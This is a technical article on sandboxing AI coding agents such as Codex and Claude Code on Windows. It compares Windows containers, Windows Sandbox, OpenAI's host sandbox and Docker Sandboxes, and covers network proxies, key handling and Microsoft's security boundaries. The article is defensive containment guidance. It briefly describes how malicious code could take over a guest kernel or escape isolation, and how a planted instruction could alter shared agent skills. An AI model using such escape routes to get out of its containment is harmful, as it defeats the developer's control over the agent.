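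Container images that Microsoft released on 8 April 2025 could fail to start under Hyper-V isolation if their update level differed from that of the utility virtual machine. Microsoft fixed the fault with an extra update later that month (Microsoft, 2025). A developer who keeps the previous image under a second name, such as `invoices-agent:march`, can return to it immediately if a new one fails.

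A container image doesn't change after it is built, so the developer has to keep it up to date, whereas Windows Sandbox picks up the host's updates automatically. In May 2026, for example, Microsoft (2026) moved its Windows Server 2025 images to build 26100.32854, and anyone using an earlier image had to download the new base and rebuild. Microsoft also doesn't support running its Defender antivirus inside a Windows container.

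### Software that needs a desktop or a full Windows

Windows containers have no desktop. The Windows Server image includes GUI APIs, so some automated interface tests can run in it, but nobody can watch them. ViniciusApolinario also warns that some testing tools may not work in containers. Windows Sandbox is a better choice for an agent that has to click through a Windows program.

Other software fails because Server Core lacks a library it needs. Microsoft's *Support policy for Windows Server containers in on-premises scenarios* advises switching to the larger Windows Server image or installing the missing library from a Microsoft redistributable package. It warns against copying library files from the host, which can make the program misbehave. ViniciusApolinario's rule of thumb is that a program that doesn't run on an ordinary Server Core installation most likely won't run in the container.

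Nano Server excludes more, but Akarsh reports that the 2025 version can run 32-bit programs and lets developers add selected Windows features.

### Windows editions and Docker's two modes

Windows containers require Windows Pro or Enterprise. Docker says that the Home and Education editions can run only Linux containers, so a student with Windows Education can use Windows Sandbox but not Windows containers. Docker Desktop for Arm processors does not support Windows containers.

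Docker Desktop, Docker's program for personal computers, also doesn't support Windows containers when installed in its default per-user mode. Only the all-users mode supports them, and it needs administrator rights and installs a privileged service. A developer who accepted the default has to uninstall Docker Desktop and reinstall it for all users. Companies with more than 250 employees or more than $10 million in annual revenue need a paid subscription.

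The developer then turns on the Hyper-V and Containers features in Windows and switches Docker to Windows containers, from its menu or with `docker desktop engine use windows`. The `docker` command connects to only one engine at a time, so a developer whose project uses a Linux database container would have to keep switching between the agent's container and the database. This could easily be annoying enough to rule out this method.

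Switching to Windows containers can also fail. In *Docker Desktop 4.54 crashes when I switch to windows containers*, a user reports an error about a missing privileged helper service, followed by a crash that only restarting the computer cleared. A per-user installation doesn't have this service, so the installation mode is worth checking first.

### When the host is itself a virtual machine

A developer who works on a virtual Windows desktop needs nested virtualization to use Hyper-V isolation. Microsoft requires the desktop's virtual machine to have at least 4 GB of memory and two virtual processors, and the physical host to have an Intel or AMD processor.

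Microsoft supports Hyper-V-isolated containers inside a virtual machine only when that machine runs Windows Server on a Hyper-V host. It does not support Windows containers in a virtual machine on a Windows 10 or 11 computer, and on VMware's ESX servers it supports only process isolation. Docker supports Docker Desktop in VMware ESXi and Azure virtual machines for customers with its Business subscription.

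Process isolation may still work without nested virtualization. Scherer used it to start a Windows container in a VirtualBox machine where Hyper-V could not run. Process isolation can be enough if the outer machine is disposable and holds nothing valuable, because a program that breaks out of the container is still inside a virtual machine. If the outer machine is the developer's daily desktop, the container shares a kernel with everything the developer wants to protect.

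### Few agents run this way so far

Published examples of coding agents in Windows containers come mainly from research on evaluating agents. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system in which an agent prepares software projects for testing. The agent picks a base image, starts a container, copies the project in and installs its dependencies. After a second agent checks that most tests pass, the system commits the container as a new image. The researchers allowed the first agent 90 steps on Windows and 60 on Linux because Windows projects were more complicated to set up.

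They also wanted to test existing agents in the finished containers, but SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code did not support Windows containers. They wrote a small replacement called Win-agent, which views and edits files and runs PowerShell commands. Existing agents still lacked this support in October 2026, so *OS-BENCH* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used Win-agent to test whether models could restore missing Windows support in 49 projects. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 10.

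Neither project tested Codex in a container, so a developer should try the Dockerfile above on a small task before relying on it. Both projects used containers to give every agent the same starting point rather than to protect a laptop. On Windows Server, Docker would have run their containers with process isolation by default.

Microsoft has not promoted the method for agents either. In June 2026, it listed process and session isolation as containment options for agents, with microVMs and Linux containers planned. It already offered cloud computers for agents but had not yet connected them to MXC. Holmwood found ten backends in MXC's first release, none of which was a Windows container with Hyper-V isolation.

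Individual developers have used Linux containers instead. Claude (2026), Anthropic's model, wrote a blog post about setting up a disposable Windows 11 machine for Claude Code at a developer's request. It runs in Docker on a Linux server, in a container that holds a complete Windows virtual machine and takes much longer to install. *Running Claude Code in Docker* (2026) describes how a developer working on Windows keeps Claude Code and all the build tools in a Linux image.

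That last choice would suit `invoices` as well, since a JavaScript project rarely depends on Windows. Linux images are smaller, more agents support them, and Docker Desktop runs them without the special installation. A Windows container is worth the extra work mainly for projects that need Windows, such as a .NET Framework application or a program that calls Windows libraries.

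## Why OpenAI decided against Windows Sandbox for Codex

OpenAI considered Windows Sandbox for Codex but rejected it, although it thought highly of the isolation. Wiesen gives the reasons in his account of the Windows work, which OpenAI published on 13 May 2026, according to *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026). He writes that Codex has to act on the user's real checkout, tools and environment, and that a separate desktop would need setup and a way to pass work between host and guest. Windows Home also lacks Windows Sandbox, which matters a great deal to a company with users on every edition, but not to a developer who already has Windows Pro.

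### The options OpenAI compared

In its default mode, Codex may read almost any file, write only in the project folder, and use the internet only with the user's permission. On macOS and Linux, OpenAI enforces these limits with existing tools such as Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Windows has no ready-made equivalent, so Wiesen examined three Windows features that came close.

AppContainer restricts an app to the resources it declares in advance. That suits an app with a fixed job, but a coding agent starts shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever build tools the project uses. Nobody can list beforehand everything those programs will need.

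Windows also gives files and processes an integrity level, such as low or medium, and stops a low-integrity process from writing to a medium-integrity file. OpenAI could have run Codex at the low level and relabelled the project folder as low so that Codex could write to it. But every other low-integrity process on the computer could then have written to the developer's source code.

Windows Sandbox has neither problem. Wiesen calls it a "much stronger box" and far more compatible with arbitrary software than AppContainer. He still ruled it out because of how Codex is supposed to work, and he reports no test results, such as start-up times or a list of programs that failed.

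OpenAI instead built a sandbox that runs commands on the host under special local accounts. These accounts can write only to permitted folders, and firewall rules block one of them from the internet.

### Sharing files is easy, sharing tools is not

InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026) describes Codex's requirement as direct access to the developer's working environment, tools and repositories. The need for repository access alone would not rule out Windows Sandbox, because a mapped folder gives the guest the live files, but it does not provide the developer's working environment or tools.

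A sandbox on the host can control file access more precisely than Windows Sandbox. Wiesen's first version let commands write to the project folder but not to its `.git` folder, where Git keeps the project's history. Windows Sandbox can't make that exception, because its `.wsb` configuration file sets one level of access for each mapped folder.

Installed tools are harder to share. A simple tool can run from a read-only mapped folder, which is how MXC's Windows Sandbox backend supplies Python. But the developer would have to install Visual Studio again in the guest, because its installer also puts registry entries and shared libraries outside its own folder.

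Windows Sandbox doesn't even include `winget`, Microsoft's command-line installer and the usual way to install tools, according to Windows OS Hub. OpenAI's *Windows*, its guide to using Codex on Windows, tells users to have `winget`. Windows OS Hub's example start-up script has to add three supporting packages and `winget` itself before it can install the first program.

The developer's settings and sign-ins are also on the host, including Git's author name, the agent's standing instructions, and credentials for GitHub or a cloud service. Other isolated environments lack them too. Docker tells users that its agent sandboxes don't pick up personal settings such as Claude Code's `~/.claude` folder, only those stored with the project. The missing sign-ins are partly a benefit, since malware in the guest can't steal them. OpenAI's design gives up some of this protection by letting the sandbox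 accounts read the developer's profile, so that ordinary tools keep working.

Background services cause less obvious failures. Suppose a project's tests use a PostgreSQL database on the developer's laptop at `localhost:5432`. Inside the guest, `localhost` means the guest, where no database is running. The developer can give the tests the host's address, but by default PostgreSQL accepts connections only from its own computer. They would have to change that setting and open a port in the host's firewall, which gives everything else in the guest a route to the database.

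### A bug fix from edit to commit

Suppose a customer reports that `invoices` rounds a total incorrectly. The developer uses VS Code on the host and works on the problem with Codex, which runs in Windows Sandbox on the mapped clone from the `.wsb` example.

When Codex changes a file in the guest, the developer sees the change in VS Code because both use the same folder. The main loss is convenience, since OpenAI's Codex app for Windows can open a project directly in the user's preferred editor, but inside the guest it would find only the editors installed there.

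The first build has to wait for the set-up script, which takes a minute or two for `invoices` and much longer for a large C++ application.

The project's automated tests can then run in the guest, provided they don't need a service on the host. Viewing a web app from the host is harder. If Codex starts a web server in the guest, the developer can't open it at `localhost:3000` in the host's browser. The server has to accept connections from outside the guest, the guest's firewall has to allow them, and the developer has to look up the guest's address. Browsers also turn off some features, including service workers, on plain `http` pages at addresses other than `localhost`, because they don't treat those pages as secure. Sign-in also fails if the sign-in page accepts only `localhost` as its return address.

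Debugging is the worst interruption. Suppose the tests pass but one invoice total is still wrong, and the developer wants to pause the program and inspect the numbers. Pressing F5 in VS Code normally starts the program on the same computer as the editor, which here is the host. The agent's code and any packages the agent installed would then run outside the sandbox with all the developer's permissions.

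To keep the program in the guest, the developer has to start it there with Node.js's `--inspect=0.0.0.0:9229` option, open port 9229 in the guest's firewall, and attach VS Code to the guest's address. They also have to map `C:\work` in the guest to `C:\agent\invoices` on the host in VS Code, or breakpoints may not match the source files. Installing VS Code in the guest avoids the remote connection, but the developer has to reinstall it and restore their extensions and settings every session, because everything in the guest is deleted when it closes.

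Because the sandbox is so awkward to debug in, a busy developer may just press F5 and run the agent's code on the host, where the virtual machine offers no protection.

Git normally requires an author's name and email address to commit, and a signing key if the team requires signed commits. Pushing to a server requires a credential. In *Sandboxing coding agents*, micahflee's agent had no SSH key in Docker's sandbox, so micahflee created a GitHub token with limited permissions and cloned the project over HTTPS. With Windows Sandbox, a developer can avoid giving the guest a credential by fetching the agent's branch on the host and pushing it from there.

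OpenAI's sandbox can interrupt a commit too. If commands can't write to `.git`, they can't record a commit until the user approves it.

Most of these interruptions happen because the developer is taking part in the work. If they had asked Codex to find the rounding error, add a test and leave a commit in the clone, nobody would have opened a debugger or a browser on the host. Codex could have printed the intermediate numbers and read them from the test output. Wiesen describes the purpose of Codex as letting agents work without the user's constant attention. The less attention a task needs, the less his objection to a separate desktop applies and the more useful strong isolation becomes.

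Microsoft made a similar distinction in its June 2026 announcement. It recommended process isolation for coding agents because editing and testing have to stay responsive for the developer, and suggested the planned microVMs for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code from outside. A coding agent that runs `npm install` on an unfamiliar project belongs in both groups, so the choice depends on the task as well as the kind of agent.

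### What Windows Home includes

Windows Home lacks Windows Sandbox, but it does have part of the technology underneath:

| Component | Home | Pro, Enterprise and Education |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Sandbox | No | Yes |
| Full Hyper-V | No | Yes |
| Virtual Machine Platform | Yes | Yes |
| Windows Hypervisor Platform | Yes | Yes |
| WSL2 | Yes | Yes |

Microsoft's overview of Windows Sandbox also lists Pro Education/SE, an edition for schools, among those that include it.

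Virtual Machine Platform is the subset of Hyper-V that WSL2 uses. Microsoft provides it on every desktop edition of Windows that supports WSL. Windows Hypervisor Platform lets other companies' programs, such as Google's Android emulator and recent versions of VirtualBox, run virtual machines on Microsoft's hypervisor.

A Home computer can therefore run virtual machines, and the lack of Windows Sandbox is a product decision. *Virtualization* (2026), a guide on the Windows site Thurrott, calls the restriction of Windows Sandbox and Hyper-V to Pro artificial. However, the components on Home don't provide a disposable Windows desktop. WSL2 runs Linux, and a company using Windows Hypervisor Platform has to supply the guest operating system and the software that manages it.

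The supported components don't always work either. *WSL, Docker and Edition Windows 11 Home Single Language 25H2, 26200.7462* (Hande, 2026) describes a software developer who could not start Docker Desktop on Windows 11 Home. The developer had turned on virtualization in the firmware and enabled both platform components, but Windows still reported that the computer's configuration did not support WSL2. One report can't show how common the fault is, but a company that depends on virtualization has to expect support requests like this.

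### Adding Windows Sandbox to Home

Unofficial scripts try to add the missing feature. The one on Windows OS Hub works like this:

1. It searches a Windows system folder for package files with "Containers" in their names.
2. It adds each package with DISM, Microsoft's tool for changing Windows components.
3. It uses DISM to turn on `Containers-DisposableClientVM`, the internal name of Windows Sandbox.

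The script depends on package files already on the computer, which fits the description of the limit as artificial. But Windows OS Hub warns that Windows Sandbox may not work on Home even after the script finishes. Pureinfotech's *How to install Hyper-V on Windows 11 Home* offers a manual workaround for full Hyper-V but notes that Microsoft officially restricts Hyper-V to the higher editions.

A curious user with a good backup can try such a script, but upgrading to Pro is the dependable solution for an agent's daily work. A Windows update could break the script's setup, and Microsoft would have no obligation to fix it. Home also isn't on Microsoft's list of licences that include Windows Sandbox, so a company that shipped the script would be asking customers to use a feature their licence doesn't cover.

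### Which reasons matter to whom

Wiesen doesn't say how many Codex users have Windows Home, but the exact share may not matter much. Even if only one in ten had it, OpenAI would still need another sandbox for them, and a sandbox that works on Home also works on Pro. Building one for everybody takes less work than maintaining two. OpenAI's guide lists supported versions of Windows, such as Windows 11 and recent releases of Windows 10, but doesn't require a particular edition.

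The elevated mode of OpenAI's own sandbox, which OpenAI prefers, doesn't work everywhere either, because some company computers forbid new local accounts or firewall changes. Company computers usually run Windows Pro or Enterprise, so some people who can't use the elevated mode could use Windows Sandbox, if their administrators allow it.

Another obstacle, which Wiesen doesn't mention, is that only one Windows Sandbox can run at a time, while the Codex app lets a user run several agent threads in parallel.

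Windows Home doesn't include Windows Sandbox, which explains why it could not be the default for Codex, but not why OpenAI left it out altogether. OpenAI could have offered it as an extra setting on Pro, just as it offers WSL2 to people who want Linux. The objection to a separate desktop must explain that part of the decision, along with the work of supporting another option. Anthropic avoids most of this work by leaving Claude Code's users to set up their own container or virtual machine.

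OpenAI has since added another option, MXC, which also appears to run on the host. Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a log of one contributor's changes to Codex, shows that Codex began to accept `windows.sandbox = "mxc"` in September 2026. A separate setting, off by default, makes Codex prefer MXC when the computer supports it. The log doesn't mention MXC's Windows Sandbox backend, and *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* describes the default process container as based on AppContainer, the technology OpenAI had rejected as too narrow. MXC may have made AppContainer flexible enough to try again, since a program can give MXC a policy that fits the task.

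According to the same log, MXC can't stop sandboxed commands and programs on the host from connecting to each other through `localhost`. This weakens the isolation, but staying on the host also lets sandboxed commands reach a test database on the developer's laptop. With Windows Sandbox, the developer would have to reconfigure the database.

A single developer on Windows Pro already meets the edition requirement, and set-up is a much smaller problem than it was for OpenAI. The developer has to write a script for one project and update it when the tools change, while OpenAI would have to prepare a guest for every combination of tools its users might have.

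The remaining inconvenience depends mostly on how often the developer needs the debugger or a service on the host. On a familiar project where the developer uses both all day, Codex's own sandbox is more practical. Windows Sandbox is better for letting an agent install and test an unfamiliar repository unattended, because the developer has little reason to connect their own tools to it and more reason to distrust the code.

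## Docker Sandboxes on Windows

Docker Sandboxes runs a coding agent in a small Linux virtual machine on the developer's computer. The command `sbx run` creates the virtual machine, gives the agent access to the project and starts the agent. Unlike Windows Sandbox, Docker Sandboxes keeps the agent's key out of the virtual machine and can limit which internet addresses the virtual machine contacts. Its main drawback for Windows developers is that the virtual machine can't build or run software that needs Windows.

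### From containers to microVMs

Docker released the first preview of Docker Sandboxes in November 2025. Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* (2025) explains that this preview ran each agent in a container inside Docker Desktop's virtual machine, and that Docker planned to give each agent its own microVM. A microVM is a virtual machine cut down to start fast and use little memory.

Docker wanted stronger isolation, but it also wanted to let agents run Docker themselves, for example to start a test database. An agent in a container can do that only with extra privileges or access to the host's Docker service, both of which weaken the isolation. An agent in a virtual machine can have its own Docker service. Docker (2026) announced the microVM version of Docker Sandboxes for macOS and Windows on 30 January 2026.

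That version still needed Docker Desktop, and on Windows it used Hyper-V. Docker told Windows users to restart Docker Desktop and launch sandboxes one at a time if launching several caused crashes. The product also had a fixed memory limit of 4 GB, according to *Running AI agents safely in a microVM using docker sandbox* (Lock, 2026). Lock, a .NET developer who tried the product on Windows, found it virtually unusable for large projects.

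In April 2026, Docker launched `sbx`, a separate program that doesn't need Docker Desktop and has since replaced the older commands. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains that Firecracker, the best-known microVM software, doesn't run natively on Windows or macOS, so Docker wrote its own program to create and run the virtual machines. On Windows, this program uses Windows Hypervisor Platform, not the full Hyper-V feature.

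The product is still changing quickly. Docker published versions 0.37, 0.38 and 0.39 within four weeks in July and August 2026. In September it added cloud sandboxes, which run on Docker's servers (InfoQ, *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud*, 2026). Local sandboxes are free, even for commercial work, but developers must sign in with a Docker account. Docker charges for cloud sandboxes by use.

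### What the computer needs

Docker Sandboxes require Windows 11, a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor and Windows Hypervisor Platform, which rules out Windows 10 and Arm laptops. In the forum thread *Failed to create shim task*, a user whose sandboxes failed on Windows 10 had missed the Windows 11 requirement.

Docker Sandboxes should run on Windows Home, unlike Windows Sandbox and Windows containers, because Docker doesn't require a particular edition and Home includes Windows Hypervisor Platform. But Docker doesn't mention Home by name, and having the right components doesn't guarantee that software will work, as Hande found with WSL2. A Home user can run `sbx diagnose` to check whether the computer supports virtualization.

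Setting up takes three commands:

```powershell
Enable-WindowsOptionalFeature -Online -FeatureName HypervisorPlatform -All
winget install -h Docker.sbx
sbx login
```

Only the first step needs an administrator. After the second step, the developer has to open a new PowerShell window so that Windows can find `sbx`. On a virtual Windows desktop, local sandboxes also need nested virtualization. If the desktop's administrator won't enable it, the developer can still use cloud sandboxes.

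### One session from start to removal

Claude Code is a good agent for this example because its own sandbox doesn't cover native Windows. Suppose the developer wants it to fix the rounding error in `invoices`. The developer first moves the `.env` file with the database passwords out of the project folder, then types:

```powershell
cd C:\src\invoices
sbx run --name invoices --clone --no-share-skills claude .
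```

On the first run, `sbx` prompts for a network policy and downloads an image that contains Claude Code, Git, Node.js and other common tools. It then starts the virtual machine and opens Claude Code in the same PowerShell window. The agent runs without asking for approval, because Docker relies on the sandbox to contain any damage.

The guest is an Ubuntu system with its own Linux kernel. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that the agent uses an ordinary account but can take administrator rights inside the guest. It can therefore install system packages, and the host relies on the hypervisor for protection, not on permissions in the guest.

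The guest also has its own Docker Engine. If Claude Code starts a test database with `docker compose up`, the database runs inside the guest, and the agent has no access to the developer's own containers. Early Windows versions left the engine out by default, so a developer who needs it can ask the agent to run `docker version` to check that it is there.

Docker offers three ways to give the agent a project:

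| Mode | How to choose it | What the agent can change on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mount | The default for `sbx run` | Everything in the project folder |
| Clone | Add `--clone` | Nothing in the project folder |
| No project folder | `sbx create` without a path | No project files |

With a direct mount, the agent edits the live files, and `D:\repos` on the host appears as `/d/repos` in the guest. The example uses clone mode, which serves the same purpose as the separate clone in `C:\agent\invoices`. The project folder is read-only in the guest, where the agent works on a private copy of the repository. The agent can still read everything in the original folder, including files that Git ignores, so the developer moved `.env` first.

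When Claude Code has committed its fix to a branch called `rounding-fix`, the developer fetches and reviews it from the host:

```powershell
git fetch sandbox-invoices
git diff main...sandbox-invoices/rounding-fix
git merge sandbox-invoices/rounding-fix
sbx rm invoices
```

`sbx` automatically adds the `sandbox-invoices` remote to the developer's repository. The last command deletes the virtual machine and everything in it and removes the remote, so the developer has to merge the branch first.

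Docker has also reduced the awkwardness that discouraged OpenAI from using a separate desktop. The `-p` option publishes a port, so a browser on the host can open a web app that runs in the guest. In version 0.37, Docker introduced experimental support for connecting VS Code to the guest over SSH. VS Code then runs the project and its debugger in the guest, so pressing F5 doesn't start the agent's code on the host.

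### A proxy that limits destinations and adds the key

Docker keeps the agent's key out of the guest with a proxy, a program on the host through which the guest's connections pass. A request from Claude Code to its model works like this:

1. Claude Code sends the request to the proxy without a working key.
2. The proxy checks the destination and refuses the request if no rule allows it.
3. The proxy decrypts the request, which it can do because the guest trusts the proxy's certificate, and adds the key.
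4. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it to Anthropic.

A malicious package in the guest therefore can't copy the key and use it later. The package could probably still send its own requests through the proxy during the session and run up the developer's bill.

The rules also cover programs that ignore the proxy settings. `sbx` redirects their TCP connections through a second path that applies the same rules but adds no key. By default, it blocks UDP, another common way of sending data.

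The developer chooses one of three starting network policies. Open allows every destination. Balanced allows common development services and blocks other destinations unless the developer approves them. Locked Down blocks every destination that doesn't have its own rule.

Lock found that Balanced covered nearly everything needed to build an application, including npm, NuGet and GitHub, but not documentation sites such as Microsoft Learn. He switched to Open because he expected to keep running into blocked sites and the sandbox held none of his keys or private data. That is reasonable for an open-source library like the one he used, but less so for a company's private source code, which malware could send anywhere under Open.

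Balanced gives such code only partial protection. The list that Lock printed included GitHub and every address under `amazonaws.com`, where an attacker can easily open an account and receive stolen files. For private code, the developer can choose Locked Down and add the npm registry:

`sbx policy allow network registry.npmjs.org`

Since version 0.39, Claude Code can reach the Anthropic services it needs under Locked Down. The `invoices` sandbox would then have access to its model, the npm registry and little else. A `.wsb` file can't limit access this way because it can only turn the whole network on or off.

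### What stays between sessions

Closing Windows Sandbox deletes the guest, but a Docker sandbox stays on the disk after the agent exits. Sandboxes on a local computer don't expire, so the developer has to delete them with `sbx rm` or remove stopped ones with `sbx prune`.

| Item | After `sbx stop` | After `sbx rm` |
|---|---|---|
| Installed tools and packages | Kept | Deleted |
| Docker images and containers in the guest | Kept | Deleted |
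| Conversation history | Kept | Deleted |
| The agent's private clone | Kept | Deleted |
| A directly mounted project | Kept on the host | Kept on the host |

Docker stops or deletes cloud sandboxes after one hour by default, so work that nobody has pushed or copied out may be lost.

Keeping the guest saves most of the provisioning time. Suppose installing the packages for `invoices` takes three minutes and each start takes ten seconds. Ten sessions in the same sandbox would take just under five minutes, because the packages install only once. Ten fresh sandboxes would take about 32 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for Windows Sandbox with cached tools and packages.

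A reused guest also keeps any malicious package, so a reasonable compromise is to use one sandbox per project and a fresh one for each unfamiliar repository. A developer who wants a clean guest every time has to run `sbx rm` after each use.

Deleting a sandbox with `sbx rm` doesn't delete Docker's shared store of skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that agents load when they need them. By default, new sandboxes for supported agents can read and write this store, so an agent that follows a planted instruction could alter a skill that another project's agent uses later. The `--no-share-skills` option in the example prevents this.

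Templates are a cleaner way to save time. Docker's *Templates* recommends preparing an image with the necessary tools once and starting sandboxes from it, much as a Dockerfile does for Windows containers. Since version 0.39, a project can also include a `.sbxenv.yaml` file that sets the agent, folders, ports and memory limit, like a more capable `.wsb` file. Docker introduced this feature as experimental.

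### How fast it starts

Docker says a sandbox starts "in seconds" once the computer has downloaded the agent's image. *Why MicroVMs* calls startup "near-instant" but gives no measurements, and Lock didn't time it.

Figures for other products don't show how fast Docker Sandboxes run on Windows. Pillar Security's *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code* reports about 150 milliseconds for E2B, a service that runs Firecracker, but Docker's own software on a Windows laptop could easily be slower.

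In an older version of Docker's documentation, *Custom environments* explains that the disk for the guest's Docker Engine took up its full 50 GB as soon as a Windows user created a sandbox, which slowed the start. On Linux and macOS, the disk grew only as Docker wrote to it. The default size is now 10 GB.

Version 0.31.0 had a worse fault, in which sandboxes on some Windows 11 computers failed because the virtual machine did not connect within 30 seconds. NewReleases' *github docker/sbx-releases v0.31.2* lists a fix for startup timeouts when the default memory setting was an odd number.

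A developer can measure a new sandbox and a restarted one separately:

```powershell
Measure-Command { sbx create --name speed claude C:\agent\invoices }
sbx stop speed
Measure-Command { sbx start speed }
sbx rm speed
```

The first command gives a fair result only if the image is already on the computer. The second measurement matters more to someone who keeps one sandbox per project.

### Docker's "no tradeoff" claim

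According to Docker's technical documentation, *Architecture*, sandboxes use more resources in exchange for complete isolation, because each one has its own virtual machine and Docker service. This contradicts *Why MicroVMs*, in which Docker argues that there is "no tradeoff" and that developers no longer have to give up speed, compatibility or convenience for isolation.

Memory use is the most visible drawback. Lock found that `sbx` lets a sandbox use half of the host's memory by default, though the `--memory` option changes this. Two agents on a 16 GB laptop could together use all of its memory. Sandboxes also can't share Docker images, so two projects that use the same database image each store a copy.

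Lock's experience of slow performance is the best independent evidence against Docker's claim. He called the slowdown potentially "crippling" even for simple projects, and it was a deal breaker for him in many cases. In *Running AI agents with customized templates using docker sandbox*, he also reports that builds of his own .NET projects hung indefinitely, although a minimal test program built without trouble.

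This is one developer's experience with an early version, and he had noticed the slowdown only recently. His session used a direct mount, so the guest fetched each project file from the host. That may explain part of the slowdown, but he didn't identify the cause. Docker's *Troubleshooting* says that commands such as `git status` can be noticeably slow in large directly mounted repositories. Docker now caches file reads by default, and in clone mode the agent works on the guest's own disk. It would be worth timing a project's test suite on the host and in a sandbox before moving all its work there.

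Some smaller obstacles remain. Lock couldn't sign commits from the sandbox, so he signed them on the host afterwards. Docker has since added signing with SSH keys, but GPG and S/MIME keys still don't work. On a company network that inspects encrypted traffic, the developer may have to install the company's certificate in the guest and in any container image that downloads files while it builds.

Pillar Security gives a more balanced assessment than Docker, ranking microVMs as the strongest isolation for agents but listing session limits and operational complexity as drawbacks. Developers who find Docker Sandboxes too slow could consider other products. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026) compares it with nono, Microsandbox and OpenShell. Of these, nono relies on restrictions built into Linux and macOS, so it is unlikely to help on native Windows.

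### What a Linux guest can't do

All of Docker's templates use Ubuntu, even when the host is Windows. The agent gets a Linux shell instead of PowerShell and can't start Visual Studio, install an MSI package or read the Windows registry. The private Docker Engine can't run Windows container images either, because they need a Windows kernel.

Modern .NET runs on Linux, so a .NET project doesn't necessarily need Windows. Lock made a template that adds the .NET 10 SDK to Docker's Claude Code image. Changing the Linux version is harder. A project at the monitoring company Datadog needed an older system, so Lock had to work out what Docker's image contained and rebuild it on another base, which Docker doesn't support.

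A project that runs on both systems can still behave differently on each. Windows normally treats `Invoice.js` and `invoice.js` as the same file, while Linux treats them as two. A test may therefore pass in the Linux guest but fail on a colleague's Windows PC, or the other way round. The project needs a final test on Windows before release.

Some npm packages install a program built for the current operating system. If the agent runs `npm install` in a directly mounted folder, it puts Linux programs in the project's `node_modules`, and the developer's next build on Windows may fail. Clone mode prevents this because the agent's packages stay in the guest.

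The `invoices` project suits Docker Sandboxes well because it is a JavaScript web application, its tests can use a PostgreSQL database in a Linux container, and the company probably runs it on a Linux server. The agent can install the packages, start the database, run the tests and leave a branch for review without using any Windows program. Windows Sandbox can't start that database container, and Docker's Windows container mode would force the developer to keep switching engines.

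Docker Sandboxes don't suit a ten-year-old stock-control program that uses .NET Framework and Windows Presentation Foundation, Microsoft's toolkit for desktop windows. Claude Code could read and edit the source in the guest, but couldn't build the program or open a window to check a change. The developer would have to build each attempt on the host, running the agent's code outside the sandbox. A Windows container could handle the command-line builds and tests if the necessary tools install there, and Windows Sandbox could open the finished program.

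## What the isolation stops and what still passes through

Windows Sandbox, containers with Hyper-V isolation and Docker Sandboxes all run the agent's commands on a separate kernel. This keeps the commands away from everything on the laptop that the developer hasn't shared. It doesn't limit what they can do with the things the developer has shared, such as a project folder, a sign-in or an internet connection, and most of the everyday risk comes from these.

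### What Microsoft calls a security boundary

Microsoft defines a security boundary as a separation between code and data that deserve different levels of trust. Its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* lists ten of these boundaries. Under these criteria, if a reported flaw defeats the purpose of a boundary or a security feature and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to fix it with a security update or publish guidance, usually on the second Tuesday of a month. Otherwise, a fix may have to wait for a later version of Windows.

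| Mechanism | Where an agent meets it | Microsoft's position |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user accounts | Codex's own sandbox in elevated mode | Boundary |
| AppContainer | MXC's default process container | Boundary |
| Hyper-V virtual machine | A full virtual machine | Boundary |
| Container with Hyper-V isolation | `docker run --isolation=hyperv` | Boundary |
| Container with process isolation | `docker run --isolation=process` | Explicitly not a boundary |
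| Windows Sandbox | A `.wsb` file or `wsb start` | Not named |

Microsoft intends to repair serious breaks in any security boundary on its list, but the list doesn't rank the boundaries or show how hard those breaks are to find. A separate account and a virtual machine both count as boundaries, yet a command in Codex's own sandbox, which runs under a separate account, still sends its requests directly to the host's kernel.

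In its guidance on container security, Microsoft tells developers to assume that a program with administrator rights in a process-isolated container can carry out any attack it could carry out on the host. Microsoft treats an escape by such a program as an ordinary bug, and investigates an escape as a possible security flaw only if the program had no administrator rights. The Dockerfile for `invoices` uses an administrator account, as Server Core images do by default, which is a good reason always to use `--isolation=hyperv`. With Hyper-V isolation, a program that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine.

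### Windows Sandbox is not on the list

Microsoft's criteria don't mention Windows Sandbox, and Microsoft considers a component a boundary only if it is listed there. A literal reading would therefore put Windows Sandbox in the same group as process isolation.

Windows Sandbox is a Hyper-V guest with its own kernel, so a hypervisor flaw that let code escape from it would probably let code escape from an ordinary virtual machine too. Microsoft rates flaws that let a guest run code on the host as Critical, its highest severity. When Microsoft compares Windows Sandbox with a full Hyper-V virtual machine, the only difference it lists under security isolation is that the full virtual machine keeps its changes.

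The isolation is more doubtful in the parts that only Windows Sandbox uses, because outside researchers have much less reason to study them. Microsoft's Hyper-V bounty programme offers up to $250,000 for an escape from a virtual machine or from a container with Hyper-V isolation. Flaws that require Windows Sandbox fall under a different programme, for preview versions of Windows. That programme pays up to $30,000 for escapes from certain sandboxes, but Windows Sandbox isn't among them. Its general awards for gaining extra rights stop at $8,000, and even that amount is uncertain because only features that Microsoft services under its criteria qualify.

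The $250,000 award is also based on conditions that a laptop rarely meets. Microsoft designed the programme around servers, where the guest is on a separate network from the host and nobody views it through Remote Desktop. Windows Sandbox normally connects to the network through the host and opens in a Remote Desktop window. Turning off the network and running commands without opening the window brings it closer to those conditions. A container with Hyper-V isolation and `--network none` meets both conditions, so Microsoft's backing is clearest for this option among the disposable environments described here.

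Docker Sandboxes uses Docker's own virtual machine program, so Docker would be responsible for fixing any flaw in it. Researchers have had far less time to examine that program than Hyper-V.

Protections inside a Windows guest do little to stop malware. The usual account in Windows Sandbox is an administrator, and Microsoft doesn't treat the separation between administrator and kernel as a security boundary. A malicious package can therefore take over the guest's kernel without exploiting a flaw. The only remaining barriers between the package and the host are then the hypervisor and the services that connect guest and host.

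### Deleted files

A command in the guest can't delete a host file that the guest can't see. If an agent in Windows Sandbox wipes its home directory after mistaking it for a temporary backup, the agent destroys a profile that Windows would have deleted when the session ended.

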